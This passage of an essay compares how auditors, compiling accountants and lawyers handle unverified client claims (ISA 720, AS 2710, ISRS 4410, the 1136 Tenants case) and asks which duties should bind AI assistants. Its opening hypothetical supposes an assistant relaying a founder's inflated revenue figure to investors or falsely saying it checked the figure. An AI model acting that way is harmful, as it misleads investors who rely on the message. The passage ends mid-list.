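# Passing on a client's unverified claims: the duties of auditors, accountants and lawyers, and which of them should bind AI assistants

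## Passing on a client's claims: the problem and the basic terms

Accountants, lawyers, tax preparers and bankers often pass on clients' statements to other people. They have not checked most of these statements, and nobody expects them to check every one. Their professions have rules on when they may pass a statement on as received, when they must ask about it first, and when they must refuse. AI assistants that write and send messages for users now do similar work.

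Suppose a founder asks an AI assistant to write an email telling the company's investors that annual recurring revenue is $2.4 million. Annual recurring revenue is the yearly value of a company's subscriptions, usually one month's subscription income times twelve. The assistant has open a spreadsheet showing $150,000 a month, which is $1.8 million a year. What, if anything, does the assistant owe the investors before it writes or sends that email?

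### Whose claim it is

The $2.4 million is the founder's figure. In agency law, the founder is the principal, the person on whose behalf someone else acts. Auditors, accountants and lawyers call this person the client. The investors are outsiders, meaning anyone other than the principal who receives the message. An assistant relays the founder's claim when it puts the figure in the email, whether it copies the founder's wording or writes its own.

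In the same email, the assistant might also add its own judgment that the company is growing faster than its rivals, or make up a customer count that neither the founder nor any document supplied. A more accurate assistant would not make up the customer count, but it could copy the $2.4 million revenue figure correctly and still mislead the investors.

Professional rules on client information deal with relayed claims, and they cover the relayer's own claims mainly when those make the client's claims more believable. For example, if an assistant writes "I have checked this figure against the accounts" when it has not, it makes a false claim of its own that lends credibility to the founder's figure. Rewording can also blur the distinction between relayed claims and the assistant's own. If a founder types "about 2.4 if the renewals come in" and the assistant drafts an email announcing revenue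 of $2.4 million, the claim in the email is stronger than the founder's.

In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) compared the ideas of an agent in computer science and agency law. They found that computer science has mostly modelled the user and the software, while agency law also covers the third party with whom the agent deals. They list honesty among the aims for which AI companies train their models, and describe it as giving accurate information without misleading the user. In the investor email, however, the assistant could mislead the investors, not the user. For third parties, Riedl and Desai propose disclosing who the principal is, so that they can decide whether to do business and know whom to hold liable. The founder's investors already know who the principal is, but they have no way to tell whether the number is right. Accountants and lawyers have much more to offer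 on that problem.

### What the relayer knows

Much depends on the relayer's state of mind. Lawyers and accountants distinguish several grades of it, which are easiest to see if a human accountant writes the founder's letter:

- Knowing: the founder has told the accountant that the true figure is $1.8 million and wants the letter to give $2.4 million anyway.
- Believing: nobody has admitted anything, but the accountant has gone through the sales ledger and concluded that $2.4 million is wrong.
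- Ignoring warning signs (recklessness): the accountant notices that the figures conflict, suspects a problem and sends the letter without asking.
- Failing to take reasonable care (negligence): the ledger is in the accountant's file, a careful colleague would have looked at it, and the accountant never did.

The American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' association, defines several of these grades for its model ethics rules. The ABA's *Client-Lawyer Relationship* defines knowing as "actual knowledge of the fact in question", but adds that a person's knowledge "may be inferred from circumstances". The sensible reading is that a disciplinary panel may use circumstances, such as the documents the lawyer had, as evidence of what the lawyer actually knew. The ABA uses a separate phrase, "reasonably should know", for what a lawyer of reasonable prudence and competence would find out.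 Carelessness is not enough for fraud, which requires conduct that is fraudulent under the local law and has a purpose to deceive.

Accountants work to a stricter test. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales has adopted the international ethics code for its members, and under the version in ICAEW (2026) an accountant may not "knowingly be associated" with a report, return or other communication that the accountant believes to contain a materially false or misleading statement. Accountants are associated with information when their name or work is connected with it. They must know about the association, but they need only believe that the statement is false or misleading. An accountant who knows that the letter carries the firm's name therefore breaks the rule if they believe the figure is false.

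The same rule covers information that the accountant believes someone provided recklessly. If a founder gave the $2.4 million figure without any basis, the rule could apply even if the figure later turned out to be right. The rule also covers omitting or obscuring required information where that would mislead.

A separate duty of due care covers negligence. It requires ICAEW members to act "carefully, thoroughly and on a timely basis", among other things. An accountant who never opened the ledger has breached this duty through a lack of diligence, even though they did not knowingly put their name to anything false.

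These terms all fit people better than software. The founder's assistant plainly has access to the spreadsheet, but people disagree about whether the assistant "believes" anything about it. The negligence standard avoids that difficulty because it depends on what a careful relayer would have noticed.

### Read, disclaim, withdraw

Most of the professions start from good-faith reliance, which means that a professional may use the client's information without verifying it as long as nothing suggests that it is wrong. Professionals also have three kinds of duty. The first is to read the claim against what they already have and know, and to ask the client about conflicts. The second is to disclaim, which means telling the outsider whose claim it is and what they did not check. The third is to withdraw, or end the engagement, when continuing would mean helping to mislead. How much of each duty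 applies varies a good deal with the kind of work.

The duties can partly replace one another. An ICAEW member who discovers that they are associated with false or reckless information must take steps to end the association. But an accountant who instead issues a modified report, which alerts readers to the problem, has not broken the rule.

The duty of confidentiality can conflict with the duty of candour. ICAEW advises its members to assume that all unpublished information about a client's affairs is confidential. The *Code of Professional Conduct* of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) requires members to be honest and candid "within the constraints of client confidentiality". An accountant who found $1.8 million in the ledger could not, as a rule, tell the investors. A disclaimer such as "I did not check this figure" is easier to reconcile with confidentiality,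 because it describes the accountant's work and reveals nothing from the client's books.

These duties mostly concern material matters, meaning those important enough to influence a decision the outsider makes. *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 720 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), issued by Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), covers the parts of an annual report outside the audited accounts. It defines information in those parts as material if omitting or misrepresenting it "could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions users take". Auditors are to consider the needs of users as a group, and the nature of an item as well as its size.

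The founder's figure is a third higher than the one in the spreadsheet. An investor who values companies at, say, ten times recurring revenue would value this one at $24 million instead of $18 million. A gap between $2.40 million and $2.41 million would normally be too small to matter, but it might still be material if the investors had promised more money once revenue passed $2.405 million. Materiality therefore doesn't depend on size alone. A material inconsistency is a conflict, on a material point, between the claim and something the relayer has in hand or already knows.

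Assurance is a professional's stated conclusion, based on evidence, that information is reliable. An audit opinion is a familiar example. Reading a document for contradictions is not assurance. The FRC requires auditors to read the rest of the annual report, but also to state that their opinion does not cover it.

Vouching is a looser term: a relayer vouches for a claim by presenting it in a way that implies to the outsider that the relayer stands behind it. An accountant who writes "We are pleased to confirm recurring revenue of $2.4 million" on letterhead vouches for the figure, whether or not anyone checked it. The outsider usually cannot tell from such a sentence how much checking was done.

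Professionals can vouch for a claim without meaning to, because people trust a professional's name. The AICPA counts lenders and investors, who don't pay the accountant, as part of the profession's public because they rely on its members' objectivity and integrity. That is a good argument for duties to outsiders who know a professional was involved. It is weaker for the founder's email, because investors may not know that an assistant drafted it. A duty there has to be justified more by the harm a false figure does than by investors' trust in the assistant.

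### Who writes the rules

Several of the rule-makers are not professional associations. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes auditing standards, and the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes the ethics code that ICAEW adopted. Neither is a membership body; they belong to the International Foundation for Ethics and Audit, and a separate Public Interest Oversight Board (PIOB) supervises them (IAASB, 2026). The PIOB also approves who sits on the two boards. For 2026 it approved an audit-policy director from the FRC for the IAASB, and the global independence leader of the accounting firm PwC for the IESBA (PIOB, 2025).

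The boards' standards get much of their force from another body, the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC). Its members are national accountancy organisations, and its *Statements of Membership Obligations (SMOs) 1-7 (Revised)* (2026), in effect since 1 April 2026, commit them to the international standards. An organisation that controls the rules in its own country must adopt the standards and support their use, while one that does not must use its "best endeavors" to encourage whoever does. An organisation may depart from a requirement in exceptional circumstances if it judges this to be in the public interest and explains why. Members' ethics rules should be at least as strict as the international code. IFAC can suspend or remove an organisation that falls short without a satisfactory explanation.

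This reaches individual accountants only through their professional bodies. IFAC requires member organisations that run their own discipline to investigate misconduct and to have a range of sanctions, including expulsion if local law permits. ICAEW is one such organisation. Its current code has been in force since 1 July 2026 and follows the IESBA's October 2025 text with some additions. A member who breaks it may face disciplinary action.

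The AICPA is a voluntary association whose members accept obligations that go beyond the law. Some state accountancy boards have written all or part of its code into their own rules, according to Thomson Reuters' *AICPA Code of Professional Conduct*, a guide for practitioners. State rules bind every licensed accountant, including those who are not AICPA members. The Arkansas Department of Labor and Licensing's *Title 17. CAR Part 235. Code of Professional Conduct*, for example, requires every licensed accountant to exercise due professional care and to gather enough relevant data to support any conclusion or recommendation.

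The ABA is also an association, but its rules don't bind lawyers until a state adopts them, typically through its highest court. The ABA's House of Delegates adopted the *Model Rules of Professional Conduct* in 1983 as a template for the states. In Arkansas, for example, the state bar studied the rules, recommended amendments and petitioned the state's supreme court to adopt the amended version (*Matter of Arkansas Bar Ass'n*, 1985). The court issued its decision on 16 December 1985, which the ABA (2018) gives as the date of adoption. New Jersey was the first state to adopt the rules, in July 1984, while Maine did not adopt them until 2009. All fifty states now have rules based at least in part on the model, but each can change the wording, so what a lawyer must do about a client's false statement depends partly on where the lawyer practises.

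The FRC, a public regulator, sets auditing standards for the United Kingdom, monitors audit quality and runs its own enforcement, so an auditor cannot avoid its rules by leaving a professional body. Its revised standard on how auditors read annual reports applies to financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2026, though auditors may adopt it earlier. The FRC refers auditors to the pronouncements of their professional bodies, such as ICAEW, for the ethics of association with false information, including the rule on knowing association.

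None of these bodies licenses AI assistants or can discipline them. Riedl and Desai note more generally that human agents who misbehave face financial and even criminal penalties, while software agents do not. An accountant who uses an assistant remains answerable. ICAEW holds its members responsible for work that others do on their behalf, and forbids them to let undue reliance on technology compromise their judgment. The founder in the investor email has hired no accountant, so although the law of fraud still applies to the founder, no professional code covers the message at any stage.

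## The auditor who reads the rest of the annual report

A company's annual report contains its audited accounts and a good deal of unaudited material, such as the chairman's statement, the directors' review of the year, and pages on governance, strategy or the environment. Auditors call everything apart from the accounts and the audit report "other information". Shareholders receive it in the same document as the audit opinion, so they could easily assume that the opinion covers it.

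The IAASB's *ISA 720 (Revised)* is the international standard on what auditors must do about the rest of the annual report, and the FRC issues a British version with additions. The FRC gives two reasons for the duty. If the chairman's statement conflicts with the accounts, the accounts may be wrong, and the auditor is about to give an opinion on them. If the chairman's statement is wrong, it may mislead shareholders and weaken their trust in the accounts beside it. Reading the rest of the report also helps auditors comply with the ethics rule against being knowingly associated with misleading information.

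Strictly, the auditor relays nothing here, because the company publishes the report. But the auditor is in much the same position as the AI assistant with the founder's spreadsheet open, since both can compare someone else's claim with figures they have. The auditor's figures are more reliable, because the auditor has tested the accounts, while perhaps nobody has checked the spreadsheet. If a chairman's figure conflicts with the audited accounts, it is probably wrong, but a founder's figure may well be right even if it conflicts with the spreadsheet.

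### Reading the chairman's statement

Suppose that a British pump manufacturer made an operating profit of £6.3 million this year, down from £7.0 million last year. The auditor has finished work on the accounts and is satisfied with both figures. The draft chairman's statement makes three claims:

- Operating profit rose by 10% to £7.7 million.
- The company's largest customer has renewed its contract for five years.
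- The company cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 40%.

By this point the auditor should have asked management which documents will make up the annual report and arranged to receive the final versions. The auditor reads all of them, but the work required varies by claim.

Where a claim repeats or summarises something in the accounts, the auditor uses judgment to select amounts and compares them with the accounts. The FRC suggests considering a figure's importance to users, its size and its sensitivity, and gives share-based pay for senior managers as an example of a sensitive figure. Any auditor would check profit. The chairman's figure is £1.4 million higher than the audited one, which is more than a fifth, and makes profit appear to have risen by 10% when it fell by 10%.

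The customer's contract does not appear in the accounts, so the auditor compares the claim about it with what they learned during the audit. This auditor read the board minutes and remembers that in March the customer was threatening to leave. The FRC accepts that memory is often enough for this comparison, especially if the auditor is experienced and knows the audit well. An auditor who cannot recall the details of a lawsuit, for example, may need to go back to the file. Less experienced staff can match figures to the accounts, but someone who knows the audit needs to make this comparison.

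The emissions claim lies outside both the accounts and the audit. While reading, the auditor must stay alert for signs that such a claim is wrong, such as a conflict with the auditor's general knowledge or with another part of the same report. Here a chart twenty pages later shows emissions falling 20%, from 10,000 tonnes to 8,000.

### From a conflict to a correction

The auditor takes all three problems to management. The auditor has to work out whether a conflict comes from an error in the other information, in the accounts or in their own understanding of the company, and may ask management for the evidence behind a claim.

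The finance director produces a contract renewal signed in May, two months after the board meeting the auditor remembered, so the auditor's information was out of date. The auditor should now consider whether the renewal affects anything in the audit, such as the sales forecasts used to value an asset. On emissions, management concedes that the 40% figure covers only one factory and changes it to 20%. The auditor checks that the final version contains the correction.

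The profit figure is harder to judge. The finance director explains that the £7.7 million leaves out £1.4 million of redundancy costs from closing a plant. The auditor asks for a reconciliation. Adding the £1.4 million to the £6.3 million profit in the accounts gives £7.7 million, and the closure cost agrees with the accounts. Many companies publish a profit figure before one-off costs, and the chairman could do the same with a clear label. But the draft calls the £7.7 million "operating profit", which in the accounts means the £6.3 million, and does not mention the closure. Under the FRC's definition, other information can be misstated because it omits something readers need for a proper understanding. The auditor concludes that the chairman's figure is materially misstated and asks management to correct it.

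Management refuses, so the auditor asks "those charged with governance", usually the board or its audit committee, for the correction. If that does not settle the matter, a British auditor considers asking them to consult a qualified third party, such as the company's lawyer. The chairman leads this board, which makes the conversation awkward, but the other directors have their own reasons to avoid a public contradiction from the auditor.

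If the board refuses to correct the chairman's figure, the auditor can describe the error in the audit report. The opinion on the accounts stays clean, because the accounts are right. In a separate section, the auditor would tell shareholders that the chairman's figure leaves out £1.4 million of closure costs and that audited operating profit fell by 10% to £6.3 million.

The auditor can also withdraw, where the law allows it. The FRC suggests this when a refusal casts so much doubt on the directors' integrity that the auditor can no longer rely on what they said during the audit. A disagreement over a label would probably not raise that much doubt, but a board's admission that it was hiding the fall in profit might. In rare cases the doubt is serious enough for the auditor to decline to give any opinion on the accounts.

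British auditors have other ways to reach people outside the boardroom. A limited company's auditor has a legal right to speak at general meetings on business that concerns the auditor. An auditor who leaves must follow the Companies Act's rules on statements about the departure, and may have to notify the audit authority. Public-sector auditors may be unable to resign, but can report to the legislature instead.

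The last step applies when a chairman's statement reaches the auditor only after the auditor has signed. If the board will not correct an error in it, the auditor has to try to tell the report's users about the error, as far as the law permits. That could mean issuing an amended audit report, speaking at the shareholders' meeting or going to a regulator. Statements should seldom arrive this late in Britain, because a companion standard forbids auditors to sign until the board has approved all the other information.

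### What the auditor need not do

Auditors give no assurance on the rest of the annual report, so the FRC does not require them to gather evidence beyond what they need for their opinion on the accounts. They also do not have to check every figure taken from the accounts against the original, so an auditor can follow every rule and still miss a wrong number in a minor table.

The duty does not apply to preliminary announcements of results, or to prospectuses and other documents that offer securities for sale. A sustainability report that a company issues separately is not normally part of the annual report, so the auditor need not read it. Auditors also have no duty to search the company's website.

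Even within the annual report, the duty weakens as claims get further from the accounts. The FRC recognises that an auditor may be unable to judge management's answers on a subject the audit did not cover, and that judgments are harder to challenge than facts. If the pump maker's report had contained no chart, the 40% claim would probably have gone to shareholders unchallenged, and the auditor would have done nothing wrong.

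### The words in the audit report

The FRC requires British audit reports to include a separate section on other information. There is an exception for an auditor who gives no opinion on the accounts at all, because further detail might distract readers from that fact. In the section the auditor has to:

- state that management is responsible for the other information;
- identify the other information the auditor has received;
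- state that the audit opinion does not cover it and that the auditor gives no assurance on it;
- describe the auditor's duty to read it, consider it and report on it;
- give the result, which is either a statement that there is nothing to report or a description of the uncorrected error.

The model wording for a clean result is "We have nothing to report in this regard." An auditor may also be unable to reach a conclusion. In one of the FRC's illustrations, a company has bought a stake in a foreign business that would not let the auditor see its books. The auditor qualifies the opinion on the accounts and adds that they cannot tell whether the other information is wrong on the same point.

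The statement that the auditor gives no assurance needs an exception for some pages. The Companies Act requires the auditor to give an opinion on whether the strategic report and the directors' report are consistent with the accounts and were prepared as the law requires. The auditor must also say whether they have found material misstatements in either report and, if so, what kind. In a British annual report, the auditor may therefore give an opinion on the directors' report but no assurance on the chairman's statement.

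### British, international and American versions

The international text requires auditors to make the same comparisons with the accounts and with their audit knowledge, and to stay alert in the same way. British auditors must also consider whether the other information appears to comply with any legal requirements that apply. A strategic report that leaves out something the law requires is misstated in Britain even if every sentence in it is true. The FRC also requires auditors to carry out whatever procedures they judge necessary to identify material inconsistencies, which is a firmer requirement than considering whether any exist.

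Until now the legal check has applied to a narrower class of documents. The previous British text, from 2019, had a separate category of "statutory other information", chiefly the reports that company law requires and on which auditors must report. The new text drops this category. The FRC's *Enhanced Auditor Reporting* (2026), its response to a consultation on the new text, explains that the growth of narrative and sustainability reporting had made the category hard to apply. The new text is not yet compulsory, so the FRC's *ISA (UK) 720* page still lists the 2019 text as current alongside it. Because of the mid-December start date, a company that reports by calendar year will normally have its first audit under the new text for 2027.

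The American rule is older and shorter. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies in the United States, calls it AS 2710. Under it, auditors read the other information and consider whether it is materially inconsistent with the accounts. They don't have to corroborate any of it, and the PCAOB says in a footnote that "mere reading" is an inadequate basis for an opinion. The rule does not cover registration statements for new securities, which have separate PCAOB standards.

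An American auditor would treat the pump maker's profit figure much as a British auditor would. The auditor would ask the client to revise it, then tell the audit committee, and then consider adding an explanatory paragraph to the audit report or withdrawing from the engagement. The PCAOB also mentions withholding the audit report from the document, so the company would have no audit opinion to publish beside the chairman's claim.

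The claims about the contract and the emissions would get lighter treatment. American auditors need not compare such claims with what they learned in the audit. But an auditor who comes to believe that one of them is a material misstatement of fact must discuss it with the client, and may suggest that the client consult a lawyer or another adviser. If the error remains, the auditor writes to the client and the audit committee and considers taking legal advice. The PCAOB specifies no way to tell shareholders about such errors.

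AS 2710 also doesn't require the auditor to make a statement about other information when the auditor finds nothing wrong. Under this rule, American shareholders are therefore not routinely told that the auditor has nothing to report, or that the auditor did not audit that information.

### The argument over widening the duty

The IAASB took about three years to settle how much reading to require of auditors. It published a first draft, *ISA 720 The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Other Information in Documents*, in 2012, partly because companies were reporting more qualitative information outside their accounts. Some of this information, such as statements on corporate governance or risk, appeared in documents that accompanied the accounts but did not contain them.

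According to the IAASB's *Proposed ISA 720* (2014), respondents to the draft found problems with the auditor's objectives, the range of documents and the amount of work the board expected. Some thought the proposals unworkable, or expected auditors in different countries to apply them differently. The board decided to consult again on a revised draft. FM magazine's *IAASB reconsiders auditors' "other information" duties* (2014) reported that this version asked auditors to perform "limited procedures" to test consistency with the accounts, and to compare the other information with what they had learned in the audit. The final standard followed in April 2015, and FM magazine's *Revised IAASB standard increases auditors' involvement with "other information"* (2015) described the task as an "intelligent read" of the annual report.

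The PCAOB considered a new standard of its own in the same period and held a public meeting on it in April 2014. The rules it eventually sent to its overseer, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), concerned the auditor's report, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on the Auditor's Report* (2017). AS 2710 remained in place with modest amendments.

American auditors of other organisations follow a separate AICPA standard, and the argument came up again there. EY (2018), one of the four largest accounting firms, opposed the AICPA's plan to introduce the term "misstatement of the other information", arguing that it would broaden the auditor's responsibilities. The AICPA introduced the term anyway. *AU-C 720 Other Information in Documents Containing Audited Financial Statements*, O'Reilly's guide to the standard, lists it among the definitions.

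British firms raised a similar objection in the consultation that closed in January 2026. Seventeen of the 27 respondents supported dropping the statutory category in principle. But the FRC's draft had also removed words that limited the auditor's work to what they did in the course of the audit. Respondents feared that auditors would have to learn every legal requirement for any part of the annual report, study how the company prepared all of it, and assess sustainability claims beyond their expertise.

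Fourteen of the respondents were audit firms or groups of firms, which had an obvious interest in less work. The objection is still reasonable. The duty takes little work because auditors compare what they read with what they already know, and it would soon take much more if they had to learn new subjects first. An auditor can spot the pump maker's profit discrepancy in minutes, but might need a specialist to check its emissions.

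The FRC replied that it had never meant to widen the duty. It restored the limit and added that auditors need to understand the legal requirements and the company's process only to the extent necessary. According to the FRC, the final text requires no work beyond what auditors already do in a normal audit. If that is right, there is little reason to expect auditors to catch many more errors under the new text than under the old one.

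### How often auditors report an error

The best evidence on the duty comes from Australia, whose version of the international standard is ASA 720. In *Understanding and evaluating the effectiveness of ASA 720*, Fu and Simnett (2024) examined 8,965 audit reports on 2,405 listed companies from 2017 to 2022. Auditors modified their conclusion because of other information in the annual report in only 3 of 8,940 reports.

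That figure is hard to interpret. Errors may be rare, auditors may be missing them, or auditors may be finding plenty and getting them corrected before publication, as the procedure intends. An audit report describes only the errors that the company refused to fix, so the pump maker's first two conflicts would not appear in it, and neither would the third if the board gave way. Inspectors could learn more from the auditors' files, because British auditors must keep a record of the procedures they carried out and the final text they read. No regulator appears to have published inspection findings on this duty in particular, though the FRC has promised to review how its 2026 changes work in practice.

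Fu and Simnett also recorded whether auditors had the documents before signing, which is not required in Australia. The auditor had received all of the other information in 85.0% of cases, only part of it in 14.3%, and none in 0.7%. Among the hundred largest companies, the auditor had all of it in only 72.0% of cases. One reason may be that large companies tend to report early and put more in their annual reports.

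The share of auditors who had received all the documents rose from 79.0% in 2017 to 88.4% in 2022. Fu and Simnett think that having to disclose what they had received may have helped auditors get documents sooner. The sample gained many small companies, which deliver earlier, but that accounts for only about one point of the nine-point rise. The data don't prove that the disclosure rule caused the rise, because they begin only once the rule was in force and include no companies exempt from it. Among companies ranked 101 to 200 by size, the share fell from 71% to 66%.

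Most auditors followed the reporting rules, but every year a few left out the required statement that they had nothing to report.

### Reading mistaken for checking

Critics worry that shareholders will mistake the auditor's reading for an audit. Accountants call the difference between what the public thinks auditors do and what they actually do an expectation gap. Some respondents to the FRC's consultation asked for safeguards so that readers would not misunderstand the auditor's role in relation to the rest of the annual report. A related proposal would have auditors report serious weaknesses in a company's internal controls. Other respondents argued that if an auditor reported none, readers might conclude that the controls were sound.

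The same argument applies to "We have nothing to report in this regard." An auditor may write that sentence after comparing five figures or five hundred and relying on memory for the rest, and the reader can't tell how many the auditor compared.

The usual reply is that the auditor disclaims any assurance in the same section of the audit report. The FRC answered that nobody could reasonably mistake the new reporting on internal controls for assurance, and that explaining how controls affected the audit would help to close the gap. A careful reader ought to reach that conclusion, but shareholders may not. Fu and Simnett call for research on how the wording affects users' decisions. They are particularly concerned about documents the auditor had not seen before signing, because readers may not know how far to rely on them.

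The wording could be clearer. Only 21.7% of the Australian reports named the documents that the auditor had read or expected to read. Most of the others used a formula covering everything in the annual report except the accounts and the audit report. Fu and Simnett recommend naming the documents. In Britain, the FRC lets auditors move the description of their reading duty to an appendix or replace it with a reference to a page on the regulator's website. This shortens the audit report, but a shareholder can then see "nothing to report" without seeing how little reading that may involve. The report must still state that the auditor gives no assurance.

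Companies can add to the confusion by how they describe the auditor's work. The PCAOB's *AI 20*, an official interpretation of AS 2710, gives the example of managers writing that the external auditors have "reviewed" the company's internal control when the auditors only considered it as part of the audit. The auditor is to look for such claims, and for any use of its name that implies more involvement than it had, and raise them with the client. If managers publish an auditor's private remark about controls and refuse to make appropriate changes, the auditor should tell them that they do not have its consent to use its name.

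## The accountant who compiles accounts from the client's figures

Auditors compare a company's claims with accounts they have tested, but an accountant who compiles accounts has usually tested nothing. The client hands over its records and explanations, and the accountant turns them into a balance sheet and an income statement that follow accounting rules. The client may then send the result to a bank, an investor or a grant-maker. Compiling accounts is the accounting work most like that of an AI assistant that drafts from whatever its user supplies.

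The American rules on this work owe a good deal to a lawsuit over an apartment building's accounts in the 1960s.

### A $600 engagement

1136 Tenants' Corporation was a housing cooperative whose residents owned shares in it. A managing agent, Jerome Riker, handled its money. In 1963 Riker hired the accounting firm Max Rothenberg & Co. on the corporation's behalf for $600 a year. Riker and one of the firm's partners agreed on the terms orally, and nobody wrote them down. Riker later pleaded guilty to embezzling about $130,000 from the corporation, and the corporation sued the accountants.

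The firm replied that it had agreed only to "write up" the books, meaning to turn Riker's figures into regular accounts. It pointed out that the accounts it had sent the corporation were marked "No independent verifications were undertaken thereon". The corporation said it had paid for an audit. In *1136 Tenants' Corp. v. Max Rothenberg & Co* (1967), the New York Appellate Division voted three to two to let the case go to trial.

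The majority noticed that the legend was missing from the reports the firm sent shareholders each year to use in their tax returns. These reports stated that the corporation had paid its mortgage interest and taxes, which were in fact long overdue.

The majority then said that even if the firm was right about its job and had "acted as but a robot, merely doing copy work", it might still be liable if its employee knew of the wrongdoing or if it had learned of suspicious actions by Riker, because it would then have had a duty to tell the corporation. The firm also kept the accounts of Riker's other cooperatives, which might have given it more reason to ask questions.

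Chesarek (1975), in *A Basis for Evaluating the Consequences of the 1136 Tenants Case*, quotes the later judgments. A sheet in the firm's working papers, headed "Missing Invoices, 1/1/63-12/31/63", listed more than $44,000 of bills that Riker had reported as paid but for which the firm had no invoice. The firm did not pursue the matter or tell the corporation. It had also billed for an "audit" and used the same word for its fee in the corporation's income statement. The trial judge awarded the corporation $174,066.93, about 290 times the annual fee.

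### What the firm should have done

The trial judge held that even a write-up requires some auditing procedures, and that the firm had a duty to detect the embezzlement regardless of what it had agreed to do. Either rule would have required accountants to do some auditing on every bookkeeping job.

The appeal judges upheld the award in 1971 by four votes to one, but on narrower grounds. In their opinion, published on Leagle, they found that the corporation had engaged the firm "to audit and not merely 'write-up'" its books. A senior partner at the firm had admitted at the trial that its services went beyond a write-up. The judges also found, as Chesarek records, that the firm knew material invoices were missing and "had a duty to at least inform plaintiff of this". The New York Court of Appeals upheld the award without an opinion in the last appeal, *1136 Tenants' Corp. v. Rothenberg & Co*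 (1972).

The dissenting judge in 1971 thought there was overwhelming evidence that the corporation had hired the firm only to write up its books. In the judge's view, holding the firm liable would stretch an accountant's job "from bookkeeping to criminal detection". The AICPA and the New York accountants' society also supported the firm, and argued that a $600 fee could hardly have paid for an audit.

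The fee is good evidence of how much checking the firm had agreed to do. It has little bearing on the missing invoices, because the firm had already done the work that revealed them. The firm needed only to write to the corporation's directors, rather than to Riker, who had supplied the false figures.

The corporation was the firm's client, or principal, and Riker was its agent, so the courts decided only what the firm owed its client. They did not have to decide what it would have owed a bank that had lent money in reliance on the accounts. The case does show that, even on the client's side, the person who supplies a figure may not be the person entitled to a warning about it. An employee who uses an AI assistant provided by an employer may be in Riker's position.

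### From the lawsuit to the 1978 standard

Since 1963 the AICPA had told accountants to mark every page of unaudited accounts as unaudited, and doing so might have helped the firm. Rothenberg instead marked its pages "Subject to comments in letter of transmittal", so readers had to find the letter to learn that nobody had verified the figures.

The AICPA was rewriting this rule while the case was in court. It issued the new version in September 1967, requiring a disclaimer whenever an accountant was associated with unaudited accounts. After the appeals, an AICPA task force decided that the rule needed no major revision, because the appeal judges had not repeated the demand for auditing procedures in a write-up. It instead published a guide, which recommended sending the client a letter at the start of the job stating that the work was not an audit and was not meant to detect fraud.

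The AICPA made a larger change in December 1978, when its first Statement on Standards for Accounting and Review Services (SSARS 1) created two services short of an audit, the compilation and the review. The standard required accountants to at least compile a private company's unaudited accounts before handing them over. From July 1979, according to Bremser and Derstine, a compilation or review report replaced the old disclaimer.

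The lawsuit was probably not the only cause of the two services, because the AICPA had begun to revise its rules before any court ruled on the case. Accountants commonly credit it, however. WICPA's *Comps, Reviews & Preparations* (2024), a course description from Wisconsin's accountancy institute, traces both services to this landmark 1960s case, in which an accountant missed an obvious fraud.

### Compiling accounts for a bank

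The international rules are in IFAC's *International Standard on Related Services 4410 (Revised), Compilation Engagements*. The IAASB wrote the standard, which covers compilation reports dated on or after 1 July 2013.

Suppose a joinery wants a bank loan and asks an accountant to compile its accounts. Before the work starts, the accountant and the owner must agree in writing what the accounts are for and who will receive them. They must also agree that the owner is responsible for the accuracy and completeness of everything the owner supplies. If the accountant seriously doubts the owner's integrity, it may be right to decline the job.

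The owner sends the sales records, the bank statements and a list that puts the year-end stock of timber at £180,000. The accountant has no duty to verify any of this, so does not have to visit the yard to count the timber. But the accountant must understand the business and its records, and read the finished accounts with that understanding in mind.

This joinery uses about £240,000 of timber a year and normally keeps two months' supply, worth £40,000. A stock of £180,000 would last nine months. The figure also greatly affects profit, because timber still in the yard at the year end does not count as a cost of that year's sales. The draft accounts show a profit of £95,000 before tax. If the stock was worth only £40,000, the joinery made a loss of £45,000.

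The accountant may know the usual stock level from other work, such as the joinery's tax return. IFAC says the accountant should take such knowledge into account. The accountant therefore has a material inconsistency to deal with, even though nothing in the owner's papers contradicts the £180,000.

An accountant who becomes aware that the client's information is incomplete, inaccurate or otherwise unsatisfactory must tell management and ask for more or corrected information. The owner might explain that the joinery bought timber in bulk before a price rise and send the invoices, or might find a typing error and correct the list. Because the accountant has no duty to gather evidence, a plausible explanation will normally be enough. An owner who lied carefully could therefore probably get the £180,000 accepted, even if the accountant did everything right.

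If the accounts are still materially misstated or otherwise misleading, the accountant must propose corrections. If the owner refuses them, or withholds information the accountant needs to finish the work, the accountant must withdraw from the engagement and explain why to management and the board. If withdrawal is impossible, the accountant must determine which professional and legal duties apply.

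Suppose instead that the owner corrects the figure. The accountant then obtains the owner's acknowledgement of responsibility for the final version, and keeps a record of how the accounts reconcile with the joinery's own records. The accountant also writes a report to go with the accounts. Among other things, it must:

- state that the accountant compiled the accounts from information that management provided;
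- describe management's responsibilities and the accountant's;
- describe what a compilation involves;
- explain that the accountant did not have to verify the information, and so gives no audit opinion or review conclusion.

This is a full disclaimer in the sense used so far, because the bank learns from it whose figures these are and what the accountant did not check. IFAC recommends considering a compilation under the standard when outsiders are likely to connect an accountant with the figures and might misunderstand how much work the accountant did. Without the report, readers could take the accountant's name on the cover to mean that the accountant vouches for the figures.

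### When the owner is also the board

The duty to explain a withdrawal works best when someone other than the wrongdoer hears the explanation. The directors of 1136 Tenants' Corporation would have learned of Riker's missing invoices from such an explanation, and could have stopped the losses. But the joinery's owner is its only manager and director, so the accountant would be explaining the withdrawal to the person who refused the correction.

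The standard does not require the accountant to tell the bank. If the bank has insisted on compiled accounts, it may ask questions when none arrive. But the owner could take a more believable stock list to another accountant. Some lawyers can go further and make a "noisy withdrawal", in which they resign and warn outsiders not to rely on an earlier document. Accountants have to consider their duty of confidentiality, and a bank is better protected if the accountant gets the figure corrected than if the accountant resigns.

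### Association with a figure the accountant disbelieves

A disclaimer would not allow the accountant to leave the £180,000 in the accounts while believing it to be false. The IESBA's rule on association, which ICAEW applies to its members, is R111.2 in the current code and 110.2 in the older one that IFAC cites. At the joinery it would cover information such as:

- a stock figure that the accountant believes to be £140,000 too high;
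- a stock figure that the accountant believes the owner made up without looking in the yard;
- accounts that mislead the bank by leaving out a required note about a loan from the company to its owner.

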